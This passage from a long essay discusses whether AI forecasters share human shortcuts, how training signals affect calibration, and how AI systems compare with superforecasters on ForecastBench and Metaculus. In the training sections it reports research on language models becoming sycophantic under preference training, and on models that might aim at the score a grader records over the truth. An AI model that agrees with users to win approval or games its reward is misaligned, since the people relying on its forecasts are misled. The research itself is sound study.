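In the model's simulations, it was best to stop after about ten rounds or fewer across a wide range of penalties for each extra round, whereas statisticians traditionally run thousands. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman compared the model with people's answers to six questions, including one about the freezing point of vodka, and found a correlation of 0.95 between the predicted and actual adjustments. In another experiment, people who had to remember eight letters while estimating adjusted less, and the model fitted their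 answers best with a larger penalty for each round.

Six questions is a small sample, and the researchers chose the penalty for each round to fit the answers. So the match shows that people behave as though they trade accuracy for time, but not that they stop at the right point given what their time is worth. A better test is to change the penalties for time and errors and see whether people respond. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) did this in two experiments and found that people adjusted less when the penalty for time was higher and more when the penalty for errors was higher.

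Anchoring on a number that has nothing to do with the question is harder to defend. Kahneman and Amos Tversky spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African was above or below the number it showed. When people then estimated the percentage, those who had seen a high number gave higher answers. *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (2017) suggests that this comes from a reasonable habit, because a number that someone mentions in ordinary conversation is usually relevant. That may explain the mistake, but an AI that can tell the number came from a wheel of fortune has no reason to anchor on it, however little time it has.

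A biased estimate could also be harmless in the model. When the task was to say whether an event would happen, bias hardly affected the number of correct predictions unless it pushed the estimate across 50%. Bias matters more to a forecaster judged by Brier score, because that score penalises the error whether or not the estimate crosses 50%.

### When a simpler rule predicts better

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue on statistical grounds in *Homo Heuristicus* that a simple rule can predict more accurately than a complex one that uses more information. So even an AI with unlimited computing power could have a reason to use shortcuts.

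One such rule, "take-the-best", can be used to guess which of two cities has more people. It goes through a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league, starting with the most reliable. As soon as a fact is true of only one city, it picks that city and ignores the remaining facts. On 20 data sets, researchers compared this rule with multiple regression, which calculates the best-fitting weight for every fact. Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 facts per comparison, while regression used 7.7. Regression was a better fit to the cases used to calculate its weights, but take-the-best was more accurate on new ones. Giving every fact equal weight, which Dawes had defended, was also more accurate than regression on new cases.

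To explain this, Gigerenzer and Brighton use a standard result from statistics:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

If a method makes a prediction from each of many samples of the same size, its bias is the difference between its average prediction and the truth. Its variance measures how much its predictions change from sample to sample. Noise here means randomness in the outcomes, which no method can predict, and not the inconsistency of human judges.

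They illustrate the formula with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They took random samples of 30 days and fitted curves of increasing complexity, from a straight line to curves with many bends. More complex curves always fitted the sampled days better, but a moderately complex curve (a degree-4 polynomial) best predicted the temperatures on other days, because more flexible curves also followed accidental ups and downs in the sample. In an artificial example where the true pattern was a degree-3 curve, a degree-2 curve predicted better than a degree-10 curve, even though only the degree-10 curve could match the pattern exactly.

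The advantage of a simple rule depends on how much data there is. Suppose 20% of all wars have a ceasefire within three months, but 30% of wars with a mediator do. A forecaster has learned the 20% from a very large number of wars, but doesn't know the 30%. If she predicts 20% for a war with a mediator, her bias is 0.1, which adds 0.01 to her expected Brier score. She could instead use the proportion of ceasefires in the n mediated wars on record. This estimate has no bias, but its variance adds 0.3 × 0.7/n to her expected score.

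| Mediated wars on record | Error added by using the general 20% | Error added by using mediated wars only |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.021 |
| 21 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.002 |

A forecaster with records of only ten wars will do better if she ignores the mediator, even though mediators do make a difference. She should take the mediator into account if she has records of a hundred.

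Experiments have not always agreed about how much data complex methods need before they predict better than take-the-best. In 2003, Nick Chater and colleagues tested take-the-best on the city problem against a neural network and other complex methods. It matched or beat them when they learned from up to 40% of the cities, but the complex methods seemed to do better with larger samples. Brighton later pointed out that this study had tested the methods partly on cities they had learned from, which favours methods that fit chance patterns in the data. When he tested them only on new cities, take-the-best won at every sample size. However, Gigerenzer and Brighton built one artificial data set in which take-the-best had no bias and still lost to a version of itself that took account of how the facts were related.

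These findings don't contradict Good's theorem about free evidence, because the theorem assumes an agent that updates its prior probabilities perfectly. Regression includes no prior that most facts matter only a little, so it uses whatever weights fit the sample. A Bayesian forecaster who thought that a mediator probably changed the rate by only a few points could combine both figures in the table. She would stay close to 20% after ten mediated wars and move towards the rate in those wars as the record grew. When forecasts improve with less information, it is because the method handles the extra information badly.

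However much computing power an AI has, it will have the same few past cases as a person when it forecasts rare events such as wars, so it should be just as reluctant to fit a complex formula to them. Computing power does help it to combine sources of evidence sensibly and to test many rules on cases that weren't used to create them. But if it tests thousands of rules on 30 wars, some will do well by luck. A language model may also start with useful expectations from the rest of its training text, unlike the methods in these competitions.

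### Whether a fast AI can do without judgement

In August 2026, the forecaster Robert de Neufville argued in his newsletter, Telling the Future, that judgement matters less in forecasting than he used to think. He still considers AI's judgement generally worse than people's, because language models haven't learned from living in the world how things tend to go. But he thinks people often use judgement only because the proper analysis would be too difficult or take too long. An AI is fast enough to do that analysis, so it can base almost every part of a forecast on historical base rates and detailed research. He estimates that a language model can do in half an hour what would take him a week.

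His examples come from Preseen, a forecasting company he works with, so he is not a neutral observer. For one question, its AI agent read election results in Amharic published by Ethiopia's electoral board. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. Most human forecasters would do neither for a single question and would probably guess from whatever they could find in English.

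The same reasoning applied in the example of the 60 questions, where a machine 20 times as fast no longer needed the quick look. If a working week is 40 hours, de Neufville's estimate implies that the AI is 80 times as fast as he is. His argument is convincing when the missing analysis is a fixed amount of work, such as reading every report from an electoral board.

His examples show an AI finding facts, but forecasting still requires judging how much those facts matter and which past elections are comparable. In Kevin Murphy's small test, a model's all-at-once updating beat an explicit formula, which suggests that a language model may make these judgements better without writing out every step. De Neufville says that AI agents sometimes misapply probability, trust their reasoning too much or miss connections that other forecasters would make. He adds that people have these faults too, and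 thinks AI will probably overcome them.

Speed also helps much less when the work grows exponentially. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reports an argument by several other writers that looking further ahead often takes exponentially more resources, because possibilities multiply and small errors accumulate. Suppose a war can go three ways each month. There are 3 paths through one month, 9 through two and more than 500,000 through twelve. If an analyst has time to follow every path for four months, an AI 81 times as fast, about the speed-up de Neufville describes, can do so for eight. To cover a full year, it would have to be more than 6,000 times as fast as the analyst.

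Neither of them would follow every path, because most are unlikely and many lead to much the same result. But deciding which ones to leave out requires a shortcut. Exact reasoning about probabilities has the same problem. Thirty yes-or-no facts have about a billion possible combinations, and 300 have more than there are atoms in the observable universe. No computer will be fast enough to consider all of those one by one, so an AI forecaster has to approximate.

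### Where prediction runs out

Even unlimited computing power wouldn't be enough to forecast some systems far ahead, because it can't make up for imprecise measurements. Heninger and Johnson, in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, discuss chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. If a measurement error doubles every two days, measuring the starting conditions twice as precisely keeps forecasts useful for only two more days. Measurements a thousand times as precise would add about 20 days. Quantum uncertainty means that no measurement is perfect.

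Weather is the standard example. Heninger and Johnson report that large simulations of the atmosphere are useful for about ten days, after which they predict worse than the historical average for the same place. So the best forecast for a day next month is that average, which anyone can look up, and an AI that puts accuracy first should give the same answer as a person who knows the local climate.

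Base rates don't always work for chaotic systems either, because in some the long-run pattern itself changes unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson think that some aspects of human behaviour are probably unpredictable in principle too. Nobody has shown how far this unpredictability limits forecasts of wars or elections. A ceasefire, for example, could depend on one leader's mood on one afternoon, or both sides could be so exhausted that they would sign it regardless of who led them.

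Sotala replies that the existence of limits doesn't mean people are close to them. Weather forecasting supports his point, since simulations have steadily improved at short range and anyone relying on intuition would have missed those gains. In the comments on Heninger and Johnson's article, several readers add that intelligence can be useful without prediction. For example, people cope with storms partly by building things that withstand any weather. When a forecast can't get much better, an efficient AI should stop working on it and look for plans that succeed whatever happens.

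### How similar the shortcuts would be

Bounded optimality is defined for a particular machine, so an AI should share people's shortcuts only where it shares the limits that make them useful. People read slowly, get tired and can keep only a few things in mind. Reasoning about just three variables saves them a lot of effort but would save a computer very little. An AI also has much less reason to stop adjusting an estimate after ten rounds. If it still anchors as strongly as people do, efficient use of its resources probably isn't the reason.

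Scarce past cases and chaotic systems limit an AI's forecasts just as they limit a person's. A good forecaster, human or AI, will start from base rates for rare events, ignore weak clues when there is little data to show how much they matter, and admit uncertainty about the distant future. Accurate forecasting requires these habits, even though they may look like human-style judgement.

Other efficient shortcuts would have no close human equivalent. One is averaging many fresh answers to the same question, which is hard for people because they remember their earlier ones. Every page an AI reads and every step of reasoning it writes out may also add to its computing costs, so skipping sources that a person would open without thinking could be efficient.

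Intuition can be efficient for both people and AIs. Sotala describes research by the psychologist Gary Klein, who found that beginners typically compare all the options carefully, while experienced people often recognise a situation and know at once what to do. In one case, a fire officer ordered his crew out of a house because the fire felt wrong, just before the floor collapsed. He hadn't known that the house had a basement, or that the basement was on fire. Later he could explain that the room had been too hot and too quiet for an ordinary kitchen fire. An AI that had learned to recognise patterns as reliably could answer familiar questions immediately and save its computing power for the others.

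But the reliability of such recognition depends on the feedback that produced it. Sotala cites a 1992 comparison of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau, in which weather forecasters and chess masters performed well, while stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts performed badly. Weather forecasters face the same task every day and soon find out whether they were right. An AI could practise on far more questions than any person, but it would still get little feedback on events that are rare or take decades to resolve. Its intuitions about next week's weather could therefore deserve much more trust than those about a ceasefire, which it should be readier to check by slow analysis where the records allow.

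## What training teaches a model to aim at

Feedback shapes intuition, and a language model gets its feedback in training. So the fourth premise, that training produces a system that puts accuracy first, depends on what the training rewards. Developers use three main signals: the text people wrote, the answers people approve of, and the outcomes of events. A single forecasting question shows how these signals differ.

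In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) built a data set of questions. One is whether representatives of Russia and Ukraine will sign a formal ceasefire agreement before 1 March 2026. The model has to answer as of 3 December 2025, using summaries of ten news articles from the previous two weeks. In one, a US official says Ukraine has agreed to a peace deal and only "minor details" remain. In another, the EU's foreign policy chief sees "zero indication" that Russia is ready for a ceasefire.

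### Predicting what a writer would say

In the first stage of training, a model scores best by predicting what a writer wrote, even if the writer was wrong. If most columnists were too hopeful about a ceasefire, the model learns to be too hopeful as well. Articles written after the ceasefire deadline would teach it the outcome, but not how anyone could have predicted it.

In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans tested whether models make the same errors as people. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The larger models were generally less truthful, presumably because they had learned the misconceptions better.

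Yet base models, which have only learned to predict text, are often well calibrated. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked many models each question 50 times and measured a model's confidence as the share of its responses that gave its most common answer. When base models answered trivia and maths questions in a word or a sentence, this confidence matched how often they were right.

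Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a miscalibrated model has missed an easy improvement. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but gets only 60% of them right. It could improve its log score on the text by making its top answer slightly less likely whenever it is 70% confident. Training usually finds corrections this simple. They proved only part of the argument, which requires the model to know, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer. On maths problems, base models that first reasoned at length were poorly calibrated, as we would expect from the argument.

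This is calibration to the answers in the text rather than to the truth. The difference is small for trivia, where those answers are mostly correct, but large for the ceasefire. If 30% of columnists expected an agreement, a model that predicts columnists perfectly will write "yes" 30% of the time, whether the real chance of an agreement was 30% or 3%.

### Learning what raters like

In approval-based training, the reward comes from raters' preferences. A rater in December 2025 can't know whether the two governments will sign by March, so she has to choose between forecasts on other grounds, such as how clearly or confidently each one is written.

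OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 is the usual early source for the claim that later training can harm calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it for the finding that this training worsens calibration even when it makes answers more accurate. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured this effect in six newer models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Calibration error here is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, among answers given with similar confidence. The figures are averages over the six models.

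| Version of the model | Correct answers | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68% | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| After later training | 72% | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| After later training, in chat format | 73% | 0.22 | 0.23 |

After later training, the models chose the right answer more often, but their probabilities became worse overall. A developer who counts only correct answers would miss the decline. The models were also more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as their own than when the same answer came from the user. The difference averaged 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers asked for the confidence.

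*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports a larger loss of calibration on a harder set of questions. Calibration worsened in all seven models it compares. In the largest model, calibration error rose from 0.04 to 0.48, while the share of correct answers fell slightly.

Both comparisons include everything developers did after the first stage of training, so they can't show that approval was the cause. Nakkiran and colleagues came closer to isolating the cause by comparing three versions of one model. The base model and a version trained on example answers were fairly well calibrated, but a version trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers was clearly worse. This fits their theory, because training on examples still uses the log score on each word, while training on preferences doesn't use a proper score. However, this evidence comes from only one family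 of models.

### Agreeing with the user

Training a model to win people's approval can also teach it to agree with them. Suppose a user writes, "I'm sure they'll sign by March. What do you think?" A model that agrees because the user expects it to is being sycophantic. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that sycophancy was widespread in commercial assistants, and that both people and models trained to imitate their ratings often preferred well-written sycophantic answers.

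Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on such preferences makes the problem worse. In the simplest case, every answer that agrees with the user's mistake earns the same reward, every answer that corrects it earns the same lower reward, and g is the difference. If β measures how strongly training pushes towards high rewards, then

new odds of agreeing = old odds of agreeing × e^(βg)

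Suppose the model agrees with a mistaken user 20% of the time, g is 1 and β is 2. Training raises the odds of agreement from 0.25 to about 1.85, so the model now agrees 65% of the time. If it had started at 1%, the same training would have raised that to only 7%. Training on approval therefore reduces accuracy most where the model was unsure, as forecasters usually are.

Raters may prefer corrections on average but give very high marks to a few charming answers that agree with the user. Strong enough training will then favour agreement. Choosing the highest-rated of several answers has a similar effect. If each answer has a 20% chance of agreeing, and agreement always gets a higher reward, the highest-rated of eight answers will agree 83% of the time. Shapira and colleagues found that rewards favouring agreement were common, and that these rewards shifted behaviour in every set-up the researchers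 tried.

Their result shows that approval can increase sycophancy, not that it causes most of it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) examined three small open models in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using versions that the developers had released from every stage of training. On three tests of sycophancy, the versions trained on example answers but not yet on preferences already scored at least 92% as high as they would after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Yang and colleagues think the example answers are more to blame, because there are far more of them than preference data, and because the data sets that most strongly activated the models' internal pattern for sycophancy all consisted of examples.

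Other studies have traced sycophancy to different training stages. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that they disagree partly because they measure sycophancy by counting changed answers. Suppose a base model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and a wrong one 20%, and a user's claim multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by five. The model switches to the wrong answer. A later version that starts at 95% and 1% has its odds shifted by the same factor but keeps its answer, so it looks less sycophantic than it is.

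Yao and colleagues therefore measured the push separately from how firmly a model held its answer, in 13 model versions from five families. Every base model already gave weight to a claim in the question, and more weight if it came from a professor than from someone unreliable. Base models largely kept their answers when a user said "I don't think that's right", but all the later versions gave in more often than the base models they came from. When the user also named an alternative, most later versions gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones.

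Deferring to a professor is often sensible, and a model would learn to do it from text full of experts who turn out to be right. A bare objection, by contrast, is almost no evidence about whether Russia will sign. Yang's base models did abandon 59 to 78% of their correct answers, but the objections in that test also gave reasons and cited sources. Together, the two studies suggest that a model learns from ordinary text to weigh other people's opinions, and later learns from both examples and ratings to give in to them. These studies tested facts and opinions. With forecasts, neither the model nor the rater has a right answer to check against yet.

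### Learning from what happened

Outcome-based training takes the rater's opinion out of the reward. For the ceasefire question it works like this:

1. Developers turn dated news into questions with a deadline and exact conditions. Here the two governments must sign a written agreement, and an informal understanding doesn't count.
2. The model sees only articles published by the forecast date. The event must also be too recent to appear in its training text.
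3. The model writes several separate answers, each with its own reasoning and a probability.
4. A separate system reads later articles and records what happened, and a scoring rule compares each probability with the result. Nobody rates the reasoning.
5. The training procedure subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. It then makes the answers that beat the average more likely and the others less likely.

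Suppose the model gives 5%, 10%, 20% and 45%, and the deadline passes without an agreement. The Brier scores are 0.0025, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.2025, and their average is about 0.064. The first three forecasts have better (lower) scores than the average, so training makes them more likely, and it reinforces the 5% forecast most strongly.

If the real chance was 20%, that is the wrong lesson. But in one out of five such cases the parties would sign, and training would push hard towards 45%. The 20% forecast never scores best on any single question, but it does best on average over all five, beating the group's average score by 0.024. The 10% forecast beats it by 0.014 and the 5% forecast by 0.001, while the 45% forecast falls short by 0.039.

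Noisy feedback makes learning slow. Levy (2025) tested this in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, using school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75. He rewarded one model for getting close to the answer. For a second, he treated the answer as a percentage chance, tossed a coin weighted to that chance, and rewarded the model according to how the coin landed. He rewarded a third only for using the right format. After 512 problems, the first model was right about 75% of the time, the coin-toss model about 65%, and the format-only model about 67%. The coin-toss model did worse than the format-only model in most runs.

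When Levy trained models on the outcomes of real events, they ended up answering 50% to everything. He had more success rewarding models for matching the current market price on 512 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Three small models came closer to the prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model, although Sonnet improved more when all four got longer news summaries.

A market price carries more information than a single yes-or-no outcome, but it is still the pooled opinion of people with money at stake. A model that learned to match prices perfectly would share the market's mistakes. Training on prices is therefore closer to learning to predict informed human judgement than to learning from events.

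### Five scores and five forecasters

Turtel and colleagues got better results from training on outcomes, using a larger model and far more questions. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 7,076 questions about politics, economics, business, science and sport, then tested it on 965 others. Each question resolved between 7 and 90 days after the forecast date. During training, the model wrote eight answers to each question.

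They repeated the training with five strictly proper scores: the log score, the Brier score, the spherical score, which behaves rather like the Brier score, and two from the beta family, which lets a designer choose how much each decision threshold counts. In the town that faced a flood, Beta(2,8) would put most households at low thresholds, while Beta(8,8) would put most near 50%. "Ranking" in the table is the chance that the model gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't.

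| Trained on | Brier score | Calibration error | Ranking | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forecasting training | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Log score | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical score | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

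Of the events in the test, 28.5% happened, so a forecaster who always said 28.5% would have had a Brier score of 0.204. The original model's score was about 9% better than that, and the best trained versions' scores were about 19% better. All five improvements in the Brier score were statistically significant, though the one for Beta(8,8) was only just significant.

The team, which included Satopää, used his method to split the gains into bias, information and noise. For both the log and Brier versions, more than half of the gain came from removing bias. The original model had apparently given too many high probabilities, and the trained versions gave low ones much more often. Part of what they learned may be that the events people write such questions about usually don't happen. That is useful to know, but it could mislead a model if someone wrote the questions differently.

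The reward depended only on the final probability, so a good hunch received the same reward as careful analysis that reached the same number. The version trained on the log score wrote about a third less than the original model, and the version trained on the spherical score wrote even less, yet both were more accurate than the original. The version that wrote the most had the worst Brier score of the five. At least in this experiment, rewarding accuracy did not reliably lead to more explicit analysis.

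All five scores are best when the model reports the probability its evidence supports. With unlimited data and training, and a model able to express any forecast, training on any of them should produce the same forecasts. But the team trained each version for only 200 steps, and at that stage the choice of score affects which errors the model is trained hardest to correct. If an event happens, the log score for a forecast of 10% is 1.61 better than for 2%, while the score for 55% is only 0.20 better than for 45%, so the first improvement earns eight times as much reward as the second. Under the Brier score it earns only one and a half times as much. Beta(8,8) gives forecasts of 2% and 10% almost the same score, so the model learns little from it about unlikely events. The team also used the same learning settings throughout, which may have suited some scores better than others.

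The smaller differences between versions are not reliable. When the team repeated the log and Brier training three times each from different random starting points, the log versions had a slightly better average Brier score, 0.165 against 0.166. The two methods still improved the model in different ways, with Brier training giving it more information and log training leaving it with less noise and bias. Someone who asks for a single forecast might prefer the log version for its consistency, while someone who can average many forecasts might prefer the Brier version.

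Averaging without further training achieved about a third of the improvement that Brier training did. Taking the median of five answers from the original model lowered its Brier score from 0.186 to 0.179.

The experiment covers one model and one collection of yes-or-no questions, and three of the five scores come from a single run. Three of the five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose software built the questions, so the company has an interest in the method working. But other teams have also found that outcomes can improve a model's probabilities.

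### Missing evidence and misreported probabilities

In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that, unlike Turtel's, has to find its own articles. The system, AlphaBet, searches an archive of news available on the forecast date, reads what it finds, runs calculations if needed, and then gives probabilities. It forecast each event on several dates before the outcome, so 1,028 Polymarket events produced 3,965 forecasting tasks.

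Ye and colleagues prove that such a system's expected shortfall has exactly two parts: an information gap, from failing to find evidence that was in the archive, and a reporting gap, from giving a probability that doesn't match the evidence it found.

For example, suppose the articles a model finds on a set of questions support a forecast of 25%, but a complete search would have supported 10% on half of the questions and 40% on the other half. Missing the evidence that separates the two halves adds 0.15², or 0.0225, to the model's expected Brier score. If the model then reports 40% instead of 25% on every question, it adds another 0.0225. Better searching would remove only the first loss, and the second would require better calibration.

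Training lowered AlphaBet's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 on 230 later events. Giving every option the same probability scored 0.771. These figures aren't comparable with Turtel's, because the questions can have several options and the score adds up the errors on all of them. On a second benchmark, FutureX, training lowered the score from 0.612 to 0.528.

To find out which gap had closed, the researchers saved the articles that the model had retrieved before and after training, and gave them to several models that couldn't search. All of these models forecast better with AlphaBet's articles than with the original model's, by 0.011 to 0.016. When AlphaBet and the original model read the same articles, AlphaBet forecast better by about 0.06, and it was better by 0.035 even with no articles. So training improved the reporting roughly four times as much as the searching.

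A proper score can lose its advantage if training divides each group's results by their spread. A common version of the method does this so that every group counts equally. Suppose an event has a 20% chance and the model's forecasts scatter narrowly around 20%. Their Brier scores vary four times as much when the event happens as when it doesn't. Dividing by the spread therefore cuts the relative weight of cases where the event happens to a quarter. The model learns as if the odds were 1 to 16 instead of 1 to 4, which pushes its forecasts towards 6%. The distortion grows as the forecasts fall.

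When Ye and colleagues included this step, the model's probabilities became too extreme and its Brier and log scores got worse, though it picked the right option about as often. Turtel's team had left the step out. Levy had included it, and later added a note to his thesis saying that this weakens his results on outcomes. His models' shift to predicting 50% is therefore poor evidence that outcomes are too noisy to learn from. It is stronger evidence that a developer can choose a reward that favours honest probabilities and still train a model to give overly extreme ones.

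### A habit or a goal

Rewarding a model for accuracy doesn't necessarily make accuracy its goal, and the model need not represent the reward at all. At least three kinds of system could give the same forecasts in training. The first aims to be accurate. The second aims for forecasts that match whatever the scoring system will record. The third has no particular goal but has learned habits that work well when someone asks it for a probability, much as Krueger's sorting program had learned to sort.

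These systems would behave differently in other situations. If newspapers wrongly reported that Russia and Ukraine had signed an agreement, the scoring system might record a "yes", and the second kind of model would try to predict that mistake. Or suppose a user asks for help planning a trip to Kyiv without mentioning probabilities. The first kind of model would look into the peace talks if they mattered to the plan, while the third might write whatever travel advice raters had liked in the past.

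The evidence from these experiments is indirect, but more of it suggests that training teaches habits. Ye and colleagues compared AlphaBet with OpenForecaster, a method other researchers had developed for training models on articles supplied in advance. When they let the OpenForecaster-trained model search, it searched less than the original model, using its tools 8.3 times per forecast instead of 12.4. Its Brier score on the 230 events was also worse. A model that aimed at accuracy would have had good reason to search more. This one may not have learned how much searching helps, but that would also mean that its training had improved only the behaviour that earned rewards.

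AlphaBet's notebook is a similar case. The version that could carry notes from each forecast date to the next did slightly worse than the version without them, although notes should help a forecaster follow a long negotiation. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because training rewarded each date's forecast separately, so the model got no reward at the time for writing a note that would be useful a month later.

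AlphaBet's improvement did carry over to FutureX, which has its own questions and answer format, so the habits are evidently not tied to one set of questions. But FutureX also tests forecasts of public events within a few months, made from the same kind of news archive, so the result doesn't show what the model would do in a conversation where nobody had asked for a forecast.

The fourth premise doesn't always require a goal, because good habits may be enough for a question about a ceasefire next spring. The difference between a goal and a habit matters more for questions unlike any in the model's training, such as those about 2100, and for tasks where the model has to identify the need for a forecast itself. Outcome-based training usually follows training on text, examples and preferences, and Turtel's team used it to train only a small set of added weights. In situations that outcome-based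 training didn't cover, the earlier training may still determine the model's output.

The claims that Yao and colleagues inserted into their questions could be used to check whether a model puts accuracy first. In some, a professor who specialises in the topic gives an answer, and in others, the user admits to having picked one at random. A forecaster trained on outcomes should take the professor's view into account because it is evidence. The random pick is not evidence, so a model that put accuracy first would give the same probability with or without it, even in an ordinary chat with a user who seemed keen to hear a yes.

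## How AI forecasters perform, and how much they borrow from people

By 2026, several contests were comparing AI forecasts with those of the best human forecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a few AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs two contests with similar results, although its professionals were very slightly ahead in one. But an AI can match people partly by using what people think, which it can look up for many of these questions.

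### ForecastBench

The institute puts together 500 new questions for each round of its benchmark, ForecastBench. Half are market questions, which come from platforms such as Polymarket and Manifold, where people are already betting on or forecasting the event. An example would be whether two governments will sign a ceasefire by a certain date. The other half are dataset questions, which a program generates from templates and public statistics, such as economic series, share prices and records of armed conflict. Dataset questions have no market forecast to consult.

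Ten days before the forecasts are due, the organisers record the price for each market question, and the forecasters see it. A price of 30 cents for a contract that pays $1 if there is a ceasefire implies a 30% chance of a ceasefire.

The scoring uses the market as well, to allow for some questions being harder than others. If p is the forecast, x the outcome (1 or 0) and m the market price on the day the forecasts are due, then

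adjusted score = (p − x)² − (m − x)²

A score below zero means the forecaster did better than the market. Suppose the market price for a ceasefire was 30% when the organisers recorded it and had fallen to 20% by the due date, and no ceasefire follows. A forecaster who said 10% scores 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03, while one who copied the recorded 30% scores 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.05.

The superforecasters and the AI systems answered different questions, so the benchmark compares how far each group beat the market. Thirty-nine superforecasters gave their forecasts once, on 21 July 2024, and 57 of their market questions have since resolved. Some AI systems have answered more than 3,000 market questions, all from other rounds. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum author, calculated the following results for market questions from ForecastBench's public files as of 11 August. On the index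 in the last column, perfect forecasts score 100 and always answering 50% scores 50.

| Forecaster | Adjusted score | 95% interval | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI system (from the startup Cassi) | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 | 75.6 |
| Copying the price shown | 0.0076 | | 70.9 |

Cassi's lead of 0.0047 is much smaller than the width of either interval. The institute's test, which covers the whole benchmark, gives a one-sided p-value of 0.41 for Cassi, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 41% of the time if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind are between 0.14 and 0.16. These results show only that the data don't distinguish the systems from the superforecasters and can't prove that they are equally accurate,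 so the institute claims likely parity rather than a win for AI.

The evidence for AI forecasters is stronger on dataset questions. They matched the superforecasters in May, and by July 17 some AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard, which scores new entries on these questions after about ten days.

### A baseline from 2024

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) disputes the comparison. The company sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it stands to lose business if cheaper AI forecasts are as accurate. It objects that ForecastBench compares AI systems that keep improving with a single set of human forecasts from July 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss a question and revise their forecasts as news comes in. In the Good Judgment Project's trials, teams consistently did better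 than individuals.

The institute lists the baseline's age among its caveats and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. But age doesn't make the old forecasts less accurate, and they beat the market at the time, with a Brier score of 0.083 against 0.100. Dominus also found that correcting for any unfairness to the superforecasters in the mix of questions would improve their score by only 0.0006. The baseline doesn't measure how well superforecasters do now, working together and with AI to help with their research.

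The published index can also make forecasters seem to be getting worse when they aren't. The superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although none of their forecasts had changed. The index depends on the market's average error over all the questions in the pool, and that error had grown by 37%.

### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus's benchmark, FutureEval, addresses much of Good Judgment's complaint because it recruits people afresh each season and lets them work together. In the spring 2026 round, ten professionals with excellent records forecast 99 questions that AI bots also answered. The professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots had an hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts or discussion. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on other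 questions, so that luck on the shared questions couldn't affect the selection. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

The score for each question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the professionals' probability for the outcome that occurred. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The last column of the table illustrates each average score with a yes-or-no question on which the professionals gave the outcome that occurred a 70% probability.

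| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent forecast |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, by Metaculus engineer Wilson (2026), is the source of the summer figure and reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935. That implies a margin of error of about six points. In the example, the bots could therefore have been as good as 74% or as poor as 66%. The change since spring could also easily be due to chance, unlike the improvement since mid-2025.

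The professionals did better against the bots as individuals than as a team. Four of the ten beat every bot, and the professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. One possible reason is that combining forecasts helped the bots more, since the professionals had already discussed the questions and probably thought more alike. But adding more bots did not keep helping. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, about as bad as the best bots' result in 2024.

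The Metaculus Cup gave AI a clearer victory. On 5 September 2026, as the Hindustan Times reported, AIs finished first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. In the spring Cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, people had taken the first two places and an AI the third. (Astral Codex Ten is the blog of the writer Scott Alexander.)

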